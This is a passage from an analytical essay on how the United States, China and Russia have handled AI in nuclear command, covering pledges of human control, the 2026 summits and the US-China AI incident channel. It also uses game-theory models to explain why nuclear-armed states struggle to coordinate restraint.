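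Three months after refusing to sign the list of principles in Spain, the United States repeated its own pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, in stronger terms than most states use. A government may accept a rule it has written for itself and still reject principles that other countries could cite against it. Attendance and signatures are therefore a poor measure of how a state will use AI, though they do show how far it wants to commit itself in public.

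### Biden and Xi in November 2024

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to weigh risks more carefully when developing military AI.

China had declined to sign a similar commitment in Seoul two months before. Experts told GZERO Media that Beijing had signalled to the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements. The difference in wording may explain the change. The Seoul text covers actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so China could accept it without promising anything about its early-warning software.

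The setting may have mattered too. A joint statement by two presidents presents China as an equal of the United States, whereas in Seoul it would have been one of 60 countries signing a text that used American wording. Nothing published about the Lima meeting shows which of these reasons counted more.

This was the first joint statement on the subject by the American and Chinese leaders. It bound neither country, set up no further talks on nuclear command and gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance. Biden left office two months later. Xinhua's account of the Trump-Xi meeting in November 2026 doesn't repeat it, and neither does the declaration the two men signed with President Putin that day. Nothing suggests that either government has withdrawn the statement.

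### The United Nations

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the following month. The resolution calls for states to maintain human control over nuclear command systems that use AI until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it.

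The United States and Russia have both promised human control, but the resolution they opposed goes further. It covers the whole command system, which the Russian pledge does not, and ties human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons. It also came from states without nuclear weapons, which would like a say over the states that have them. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the vote is not binding. It shows that a large majority of states wants a rule, and that the United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's warheads, do not want that majority to write it.

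The NPT gives states without nuclear weapons a different sort of leverage. Most of the world's countries have renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty, and they meet the five recognised nuclear powers at a review conference every few years. For the 2026 conference, the United States and Russia submitted the pledges quoted in the table, and France referred to the 2022 joint commitment in its report. Such reports have some value because other governments can quote them if a state later changes course.

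The discussions did not lead to a common rule. In July 2026, after the conference, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussion among the major nuclear-armed states about how to put human control into practice. An NPT agreement would also leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

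Another set of UN talks, in Geneva, deals with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a group of government experts has a mandate to draw up elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single participant can block a text. Russia's objection to terms such as "meaningful human control" is therefore a serious obstacle, because a rule would naturally be based on those terms. The convention covers conventional weapons, so it is poorly suited to regulating nuclear command, but an agreement under it could still reduce the risk of autonomous attacks on forces that serve both conventional and nuclear purposes.

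### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted official contact on AI between the US and Chinese governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, who confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold an AI dialogue. He called the two countries the "two leading AI powers" and said they should promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

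In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May on the summit, the White House also announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" concerns second strikes and launch incentives, but here it describes relations in general, including trade.

The American and Chinese governments both used the term "strategic stability" loosely, but in different ways. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". The Americans presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while the Chinese presented it as a doctrine for the relationship. Such ambiguity helps two governments leave a meeting on good terms, but it would be a problem in an agreement on AI, where each side would need to know what the other had promised not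 to do.

Specialists who assessed the visit for DigiChina's *Forum* said that progress on science and technology was uneven and that the promise of the new channels was uncertain. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, state media and commentators in China suspected Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, and expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever the talks achieved.

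### Washington, September 2026

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as candid and constructive. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on a channel for warning of serious incidents. Bessent led the American side in both the economic talks and the talks on AI risk.

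On 25 and 26 September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and the incident channel. They published separate texts, and the American one is a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
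| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are small. "By November" would have allowed an October meeting, unlike "in November". Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests the governments counted their talks before the summit as the first.

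The American and Chinese accounts also differ on what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration calls AI "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text, which appeared within a day, used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the first Chinese news report of the agreement. Either the two sides understood the conversation differently, or China agreed to something about American usage without intending to adopt the term itself.

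The difference in terms does little harm for now, because both governments plainly mean the same technology. But researchers use "super intelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, and someone who read it that way could conclude that a malfunction in ordinary warning software was not an "SI incident" and did not require a call. A binding agreement would need one definition in both languages, which could take a long time to negotiate, since the two governments have not settled on a name.

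The two governments have explained little about the channel. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Some observers compared it to the Cold War hotline, but the leaders connected by that hotline already knew what kind of crisis it was for. On 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

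Foreign Minister Wang Yi described a broader agreement than the one in the published text. According to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. "Misuse" could cover anything from terrorism to American military AI, so this commits neither side to much.

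At the September summit, the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). This may reduce nuclear risk more than the AI channel, because military officers would need to talk to each other if American software mistook a Chinese satellite launch for an attack. The governments have not explained whether such a case would be handled through the AI channel, the military one or both.

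China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official Chinese list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). None of the published passages on AI limits what either country may build or deploy.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

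The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, which AsiaOne reported, he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. The first covers any military decision, which would include a missile defence battery choosing which of 20 incoming rockets to hit in the next few seconds. The second and third cover only major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who switches on a system in the morning is in some sense involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon.

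Beijing's published reports of the meeting do not confirm this account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention the armed forces when discussing AI, and it presents the statement as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men. The joint result it records is a plan to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

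The longer Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, has no military clause either. It shows the two presidents still using different names for the technology two months after the White House announced a common term. Xi uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, while the reporters translate Trump's term as the Chinese for "super intelligence". Trump lists it with farm products and energy as a field for closer cooperation.

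Xi's sentence is compatible with Bessent's account, and China's silence does not prove that Bessent made it up. Leaders often say things in private that their officials prefer not to publish. China's 2025 white paper had already called for human control of weapons systems, so Xi would have had little difficulty agreeing. But an understanding that only one party has described is hard to rely on, because China could later deny its terms without contradicting anything it has published. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

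According to The Korea Times, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing. In September he had been reluctant to add any. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant only the measures that the two governments had already announced.

It is also unclear whether the separate exchange promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the talks were still pending. Neither the Chinese reports of that meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives their officials another deadline.

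### What the three American commitments would forbid

If China did agree to what Bessent described, the new understanding would be wider than the Lima statement in one respect and narrower than the American pledge in another. The table shows how all three would apply to some invented cases, based on the most natural reading of each. A government's lawyers might well read them differently.

| Case | US pledge, May 2026 | Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Understanding as Bessent described it, 2026 |
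|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear missile without any order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The President orders a launch on the basis of an AI assessment that no person has checked | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Autonomous drones attack a nuclear missile base and no person approves the attack | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden, if the attack is "major" |
| A leader switches on a system that will launch if an attack destroys the capital | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

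All three pledges rule out the first case, and no government has publicly claimed a right to do it. The second is more likely to lead to disaster for a state whose officers trust their software, and only the American pledge seems to cover it.

The Shenzhen understanding would add something new in the third case, because the nuclear pledges do not cover conventional weapons, even when the target is another state's nuclear force. A rule that a person must approve any major attack would cover the drones. It would also give the other side some reason to believe that an attack on its missiles was deliberate and not a malfunction, though the other side might not find that reassuring.

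The last case resembles the Soviet Perimeter system. A human authorizes the launch, but hours or days beforehand and without knowing the circumstances in which it will happen. A government that wanted such a system could claim to keep all three commitments.

### Trump, Xi and Putin

The first summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents took place in Shenzhen on the same day as the Trump-Xi meeting. Trump's stated aim was denuclearisation (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). He opened by saying that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). He also admitted that giving them up was not easy. Xi called for every effort to prevent nuclear war and for respect for the NPT, but did not offer to reduce China's arsenal.

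The declaration that followed has four points, and Xinhua published it in full. The first three cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The fourth is two sentences on nuclear weapons, in which the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

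Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the first of these sentences 41 years earlier. The five nuclear powers of the NPT repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine and Russian leaders began to make nuclear threats. Repeating the sentence does no harm, and silence might have alarmed people, but there is little visible evidence that it has restrained anyone.

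The promise of talks is more interesting because it includes China, which has refused to negotiate reductions. China would have to concede less in talks about nuclear risks than in talks about warhead numbers, since risk talks could cover hotlines or launch notifications without limiting the size of arsenals. Wang Yi said that the three countries would keep in touch at the working level. The leaders did not name negotiators or set a date for a first meeting.

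The declaration does not set any limits to replace those of New START. It also does not mention AI, although Trump and Xi discussed AI in the same city that day. The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI that does not include Russia, and all three countries have promised a dialogue on nuclear risks with no stated role for AI. Diplomats could raise the use of AI in nuclear command in either dialogue, but it is not a declared subject of either.

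Putin said that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, though he thought the meeting had helped the three sides understand one another before any future talks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the line on nuclear war "positive" but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

Other analysts were harsher. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, thought Putin had gained credibility and Trump "a photo opportunity he didn't need". Croucher thought nearly every point either shielded the three leaders from accountability or repeated an old promise. Lotz was milder, noting that few experts had expected an arms control result. Their judgement of the text seems fair, but the summit could still matter if the promised talks begin, because the three governments had no joint nuclear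 dialogue before it.

### Which steps limit anything

Since 2022, governments have agreed only to steps that restrict how a state may use AI or that help governments talk to each other. No two rivals have agreed to limit how capable their AI may be. The only measure in the table that restricts capability is the November 2026 chip rule, which the United States imposed without China's consent.

| Step | Effect | Binding? | Who can check it? |
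|---|---|---|---|
| National pledges of human control, 2022–26 | Limits use | No | Nobody outside the state |
| REAIM summit texts, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Limit use | No | Nobody |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Limits use | No | Neither side |
| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | Asks states to limit use | No | Nobody |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Communication only | No | Each side sees whether the other takes part |
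| US-China memorandum on military crises, agreed in September 2026 but still to be signed at that time | Communication only | Probably not | Each side sees whether the other answers |
| Trump-Xi understanding on military AI, as Bessent described it | Limits use | No | Neither side |
| Trump-Xi-Putin declaration, November 2026 | Communication only | No | Each side sees whether talks begin |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Limits China's capability | Yes, under US law | The US government |

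## Why trust and coordination fail among several nuclear-armed states

Distrust, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason governments have not agreed to limit what their AI can do. A trust deficit exists when states doubt that others will keep a deal, and a coordination deficit exists when states that would accept restraint cannot agree on the terms, who moves first or where to negotiate. Better inspections might reduce a trust deficit, but they would not settle whether the United States and Russia should count British warheads.

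A government may also prefer to have no limits. Neither inspectors nor a better forum would change its mind, and it has good reason to present its refusal as distrust or a disagreement over terms.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory has standard models for two situations that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

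The invented payoffs below are for one state facing a single rival.

| Game | The state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 3 | 3 |

The games differ only in what a state gets by racing while its rival holds back. When it gets 5, both states race and end up with 3 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had held back. Even complete confidence in the rival would not help, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back still gains most by racing. The states need penalties or inspections that make cheating less rewarding. When a state gets only 3 by racing alone, it does best by holding back if it is sure its rival will too, so reassurance may be enough.

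The game that nuclear-armed states are playing probably depends on how AI is used. Automatic launch systems resemble a stag hunt, because a government gains little from being the only one with such a system and would be safer if nobody had one. The contest to find the other side's submarines looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because being the only one able to do so would be an enormous advantage.

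In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) describes Chinese concern that American AI surveillance could locate China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea. Yuan also cites a study reporting that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines worldwide. If the concern and the study are both right, each country is seeking an advantage it fears the other will gain, and better mutual understanding would not remove the temptation to seek it.

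### More states, more doubt

Even in a stag hunt, restraint becomes harder as the number of states grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restraint is worth 4 to a state if every other state also restrains and 0 otherwise, while racing is always worth 3. If *P* is the chance that all the others restrain, restraint is worth 4*P* on average, so *P* has to be at least 75 per cent for restraint to be worth as much as racing.

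With two states, each needs at least 75 per cent confidence in the other. With *n* states, if a state's doubts about its rivals are independent, its confidence *c* in each one must satisfy *c*^(*n* − 1) ≥ 0.75. The last two columns show the results if every state is 90 per cent confident in each rival.

| Number of states | Confidence needed in each rival | Chance that all rivals restrain, at 90% each | Value of restraint (racing = 3) |
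|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 3.60 |
| 3 | 87% | 81% | 3.24 |
| 5 | 93% | 66% | 2.62 |
| 9 | 96.5% | 43% | 1.72 |

Two or three states that are 90 per cent sure of each other should show restraint, but five or nine should race. This is because an arrangement among more states can fail in more ways, even if each state is just as trustworthy.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the doubts about each rival share a cause. If all eight rivals would respond to one event in the same way, they would all hold back or all race, and 90 per cent confidence in each would be enough however many there were.

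The assumption that one racer ruins everything is also too strict. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while Britain, France and China had no treaty limits. If restraint among nine states still had a payoff of 4 with one rival racing, 90 per cent confidence in each rival would give an 81 per cent chance of success instead of 43 per cent, making restraint the better choice. The number of holdouts an agreement can survive may therefore matter as much as the level of trust.

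### Unequal arsenals and conflicting conditions

Unlike the players in the example, the nuclear-armed states are unequal. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, compares four sets of nuclear relationships. The United States had around 3,700 warheads in 2025 and China around 600, twice as many as in 2020. If both halved their stockpiles, the United States would have 1,850 and China 300. Chinese officials cite the difference in stockpile size when they decline to discuss numbers.

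The United States says a new agreement has to include China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio considers real arms control in this century impossible without China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Sputnik also reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington said on 15 October 2026 that arms control consultations were possible, but that the United States had to create the conditions for them, above all by respecting China's key interests.

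Russia has a different condition for any comprehensive new agreement with the United States. Its officials have repeatedly said that Britain and France should be included, because Russia regards the three NATO members as one nuclear alliance. Britain and France keep far smaller forces and no longer publish full figures for them, so negotiators would first have to persuade both to join and then to disclose the size of their arsenals.

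| Government | What it asks for | Who would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China's participation in a new nuclear agreement | China |
| China | American respect for its key interests | United States |
| Russia | British and French forces in any comprehensive deal | Britain and France |

All three governments could sincerely want talks and still wait forever for their conditions to be met. They could also be setting conditions they expect nobody to meet, as a polite way of refusing. Outsiders can find out only if someone meets a condition and the government that set it then has to decide whether to negotiate.

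China has proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT promise each other never to use nuclear weapons first. When American officials ask for talks on strategic stability, Chinese officials have replied that China's no-first-use pledge already makes its peaceful intentions clear. Each side wants to start with the subject the other wants to leave out. Distrust makes this worse. The Chatham House paper notes that China's new missile silos are easy to find and therefore vulnerable, which casts doubt on whether the pledge would hold in a crisis.

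Some aims cannot be reconciled at all. Suppose the United States (*U*) insists on at least as many warheads as Russia (*R*) and China (*C*) combined, so that it can target both forces, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States:

*U* ≥ *R* + *C* and *R* ≥ *U*.

Both conditions hold only if *C* is zero. No inspection system could rescue that negotiation, since the difficulty has nothing to do with cheating.

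Some American strategists want a larger arsenal to counter Russia and China together, while others think the present one is enough to deter both. The Chatham House paper predicts that the United States will be unable to negotiate reductions until this debate is clearer. It also argues that China cannot reach parity by building more, because American strategy relies on being able to target an enemy's nuclear forces and any large Chinese increase would prompt an American one. This gives China a reason to talk early, but Chinese leaders who expect AI to make their launchers easier to find may want more of them before discussing limits.

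### From Washington to Islamabad

A decision in the United States can affect Pakistan without any American official intending it. If better American surveillance leads China to expand its nuclear forces, India may respond to China, and Pakistan may respond to India. The United States and India have also greatly expanded their cooperation on defence technology to counter China, which worries Pakistan more directly. Pakistan could react by moving closer to China, which would give India another reason for concern.

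Suppose each country in this chain restrains itself 90 per cent of the time if the one before it does, and always builds up if the one before it builds up. If the United States restrains itself, the probability of restraint is 90 per cent for China, 81 per cent for India and about 73 per cent for Pakistan.

Each country is fairly likely to show restraint, but the chance that all three do is just below the 75 per cent needed in the earlier example. Restraint by one country can also encourage restraint in the next country in the chain, so a Chinese decision to stop expanding its arsenal might do more to calm India and Pakistan than anything those two could agree alone.

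The chain is a plausible forecast, but its later links have the least evidence. India and Pakistan also have a dispute over Kashmir that doesn't depend on what China builds.

A bargain between two states can also alarm a third. European members of NATO have worried that an American-Russian agreement might leave them vulnerable to Russian pressure. The Chatham House paper describes a hypothetical Russian offer to withdraw its nuclear weapons from Belarus if the United States withdraws its own from Europe. American and Russian officials might consider the exchange fair, but European governments could see it as the end of American protection.

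### When one dispute stops another

Governments often make progress in one field depend on another, a practice called linkage. Russia has tied arms control to Western support for Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan and trade.

The AI talks of 2026 could have ended the same way. On 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales to Taiwan* (2026) reported that China had told the United States it would call off the visit if Washington approved an arms sale to Taiwan beforehand. The visit produced the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents, and approving the sale might have prevented both.

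Trump said in May that arms sales to Taiwan could be "a very good negotiating chip". Using them that way might win concessions from China, but his remark raised doubts about American commitments to allies in Asia.

Chips are tied even more closely to the AI talks. Trump confirmed after his May visit to Beijing that the agenda had included both AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Next Web. China has its own leverage in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites an estimate that American imports of the rare earths China restricted in April 2025 fell by about 75 per cent, from 76.8 tonnes a month to 19.3.

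If four linked disputes each have an independent one in ten chance of stopping a meeting, the meeting will go ahead only about 66 per cent of the time. But linkage also gives governments more to lose by walking out. A government that wants lower tariffs or more rare earths will hesitate to cancel a summit over chips. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that on 17 November China condemned the new American chip rule and promised any countermeasures it considered necessary. Xi still met Trump two days later.

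Linkage seems to have helped in September. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations they were holding anyway. The White House then announced the incident channel together with understandings on Iran and on tolls in international waterways, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A Chinese assessment, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), said the earlier summit had helped put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. But the channel required little of either country, so they might have agreed to it without the rest of the package.

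A package deal can also make safety commitments something to trade for other concessions. If Chinese officials think the United States will relax its chip controls in return for an AI agreement, they have a reason to hold out for that concession, and Americans who favour strict controls have a reason to oppose the talks. IANS reported that some supporters of strict controls feared before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump would bargain with the new restrictions, though nothing showed that he meant to.

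Ending the linked dispute may not be enough either. The Chatham House paper argues that peace in Ukraine would help arms control only if Russian leaders concluded that they could not solve their security problems by force. A settlement they regarded as a victory might convince them that they could. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin got around the war by leaving Ukraine out of their declaration, although Trump had promised to raise the subject, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*.

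Contacts between armed forces are especially exposed to political quarrels. In November 2024, within days of the Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, China's defence minister declined to meet the American side. It was the first breakdown in military talks between the two countries in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). The two presidents had agreed on a principle that their armed forces would have to carry out, but the heads of those forces were not meeting.

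### One program, five forums

Governments discuss nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, military AI and civilian AI in separate forums, with different members and definitions. For example, a commercial model could be turned into a program that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite photographs, and officers could use it to plan both conventional and nuclear operations. Any of the forums below might have grounds to discuss that program.

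| Forum | Who takes part | Why the program might escape |
|---|---|---|
| P5 process, for nuclear risks | The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT | It is not a nuclear weapon |
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | Parties to a convention on conventional weapons | It finds targets but does not attack them |
| REAIM summits on military AI | Dozens of states; Russia was not invited to the first two | The United States and China did not sign the 2026 principles |
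| US-China AI dialogue | Two states | The published terms concern AI risks in general |
| Promised dialogue on nuclear risks | United States, China and Russia | AI is not a declared subject |

A diplomat in almost any of these meetings could truthfully say that the software should be discussed in another forum. Such software might threaten the mobile launchers of India and Pakistan, but neither country takes part in the P5 process or the two dialogues among the largest powers.

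All five members of the P5 process have endorsed some form of human control in nuclear command, so it seems a natural place to discuss AI's role there. But its meetings have reportedly become less and less productive, and Russia has shown little interest in using them to discuss new technologies. The five have discussed a shared crisis hotline since 2019 but have not adopted one, although a Californian think tank is developing a prototype.

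An advantage of separate forums is that a quarrel in one need not end the work in another, but this protects a subject only if more than one forum covers it. Governments can discuss software like the program above in several forums, but they are not obliged to discuss it in any of them.

### Negotiators and companies

Someone has to turn a president's promise into definitions, procedures and lists of equipment. Layoffs and restructuring at the US State Department have left the United States less able to do this. Former officials and other experts still have much of the knowledge and could pass it on through unofficial meetings, known as track 2 dialogues. Visa restrictions and sanctions on research institutes have made such meetings between Americans and Russians harder to arrange.

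The United States and China have even less experience to draw on. They have never had an arms control agreement with each other, so neither government can bring back officials who implemented one. Talks on AI in nuclear command would also need people who understand both warning systems and machine learning, and there are probably few of them.

This shortage might help explain why the 2026 summits produced an incident channel but no published definition of an incident. Disagreement or secrecy could explain it equally well.

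Officials in Washington also disagree about what they want from China. IANS, citing The New York Times, reported that Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and much of the National Security Council staff supported broader limits on chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a softer approach. A Chinese negotiator has to guess which of them will prevail and whether Trump will overrule them all. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Trump, told the newspaper that the president's confidence in his own dealmaking could make American policy towards China less consistent.

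Two-thirds of the Senate must also approve any American treaty, which usually takes votes from both parties. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, called the three-way summit in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment", according to The Korea Times. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making informal commitments, but their successors can drop those more easily. A rival therefore has to judge whether the next American government, as well as the present one, would keep its commitments.

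Companies also complicate coordination because they own most of the leading models and design the chips but do not sign treaties. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were expected at the state dinner for Xi in September and had been in Beijing in May. Sales of chips that Washington had licensed for China were still stalled. The executives' access to both presidents had not settled even this commercial issue, in which one of the companies had an obvious interest.

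A government that promises restraint has to make its companies comply. Suppose a rival is 95 per cent sure that the government will keep its word, and 95 per cent sure that each of three companies will obey. If these four outcomes are independent, the rival's confidence in the country as a whole is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. In the stag hunt above, that would be enough for an agreement between two states but not among three.

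A state could enforce a treaty on its companies through licences, contracts and criminal law, in the same way that the American chip rule binds Nvidia. But legislators would have to pass the necessary rules, and companies would lobby over the definitions in them.

### One regime or several agreements

A consolidated regime, with one connected set of binding rules, would address many of these problems. Negotiators could settle on common definitions, and no state could avoid a difficult subject by moving it to another forum. They could also trade across fields, for example by exchanging limits on American surveillance for limits on Chinese missiles. Separate agreements make such trades difficult and can push competition into areas they don't cover. Russia has developed strategic nuclear weapons that fell outside New START, and Putin's 2025 offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits did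 not cover them.

A single regime is difficult to negotiate because it combines all the disputes. Russia's demand about Britain and France, China's objection to numbers, and disagreements over Taiwan, Ukraine and chips could each hold up the whole agreement. A stag hunt with nine players is a fair model of a regime that fails if any member stays out.

Messmer argues for smaller steps, and defines arms control broadly enough to include dialogues, confidence-building measures and rules of behaviour. States that are not ready for a binding treaty might still accept technical talks about how a new system fits their nuclear doctrine. They probably will not share the code for their military software, so they may find it easier to agree on rules about behaviour than on rules about the technology. Messmer also recommends starting with subjects on which governments do not yet hold fixed positions.

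Bonnie Glaser makes a similar case in the German Marshall Fund's analysis. She considers cuts in nuclear arsenals unlikely but thinks the United States, China and Russia could hold a dialogue on crisis communication, doctrine, new technologies and nuclear testing.

Narrow agreements have survived bad relations before. India and Pakistan set up a military hotline in 1971, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's civilian nuclear facilities, and later made agreements on military exercises, missile tests and nuclear accidents. Their formal dialogue on further measures has been suspended since 2012, yet the hotline helped them reach a ceasefire in May 2025.

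The same record shows that such agreements may achieve little. India and Pakistan have officially launched a hotline between their prime ministers twice, but it is still rarely used. Over the past decade, each conflict between the two countries has escalated a little further than the one before. The agreements gave officers a way to stop the fighting, but did not prevent it or keep either country from developing its forces.

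Messmer's view of what is feasible draws partly on a survey of arms control experts in Europe and North America. Only ten of the more than 30 experts replied, so the survey is weak evidence of expert opinion. It is also little help in judging what Chinese, Russian, Indian or Pakistani officials would accept. Most of the respondents thought new American-Russian arms control would probably require a crisis, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis. Waiting for a crisis is dangerous, and one that moved faster because of AI might leave less time to learn from it.

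On balance, separate agreements are more realistic, because two or three states can begin without waiting for all nine. They suit problems that resemble a stag hunt, such as automatic launch, where each government mostly needs to know that the others will hold back. They are much less promising for submarine tracking, where cheating brings a large advantage and a state would want something valuable in return for giving up that advantage. Such an exchange needs a bargain that covers other issues too, even if only two or three states take part.

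## What rivals can do when they do not trust each other

Governments that refuse to limit their AI can still agree to warn each other when it goes wrong. Rivals can accept this kind of confidence-building measure even if each expects the other to cheat on any larger agreement. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the US-China AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. Lonergan would therefore judge them by whether they could reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, rather than as arms control.

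Even a move meant to reassure can look like a threat. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. A message explaining the move might have helped if the Chinese team had had reason to believe it.

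A measure is most likely to last if each side would keep it for selfish reasons. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that talks on AI need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. A measure is also more likely to last if it reveals little and if both sides use it often enough in calm times to find out whether it works. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds a harder condition, that any such measure requires efforts to move beyond the security dilemma. Xiao (2026) is more hopeful in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, and two Cold War agreements support that view.

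### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. He announced the withdrawal of the missiles on Radio Moscow, partly because diplomatic channels were so slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, which opened that August.

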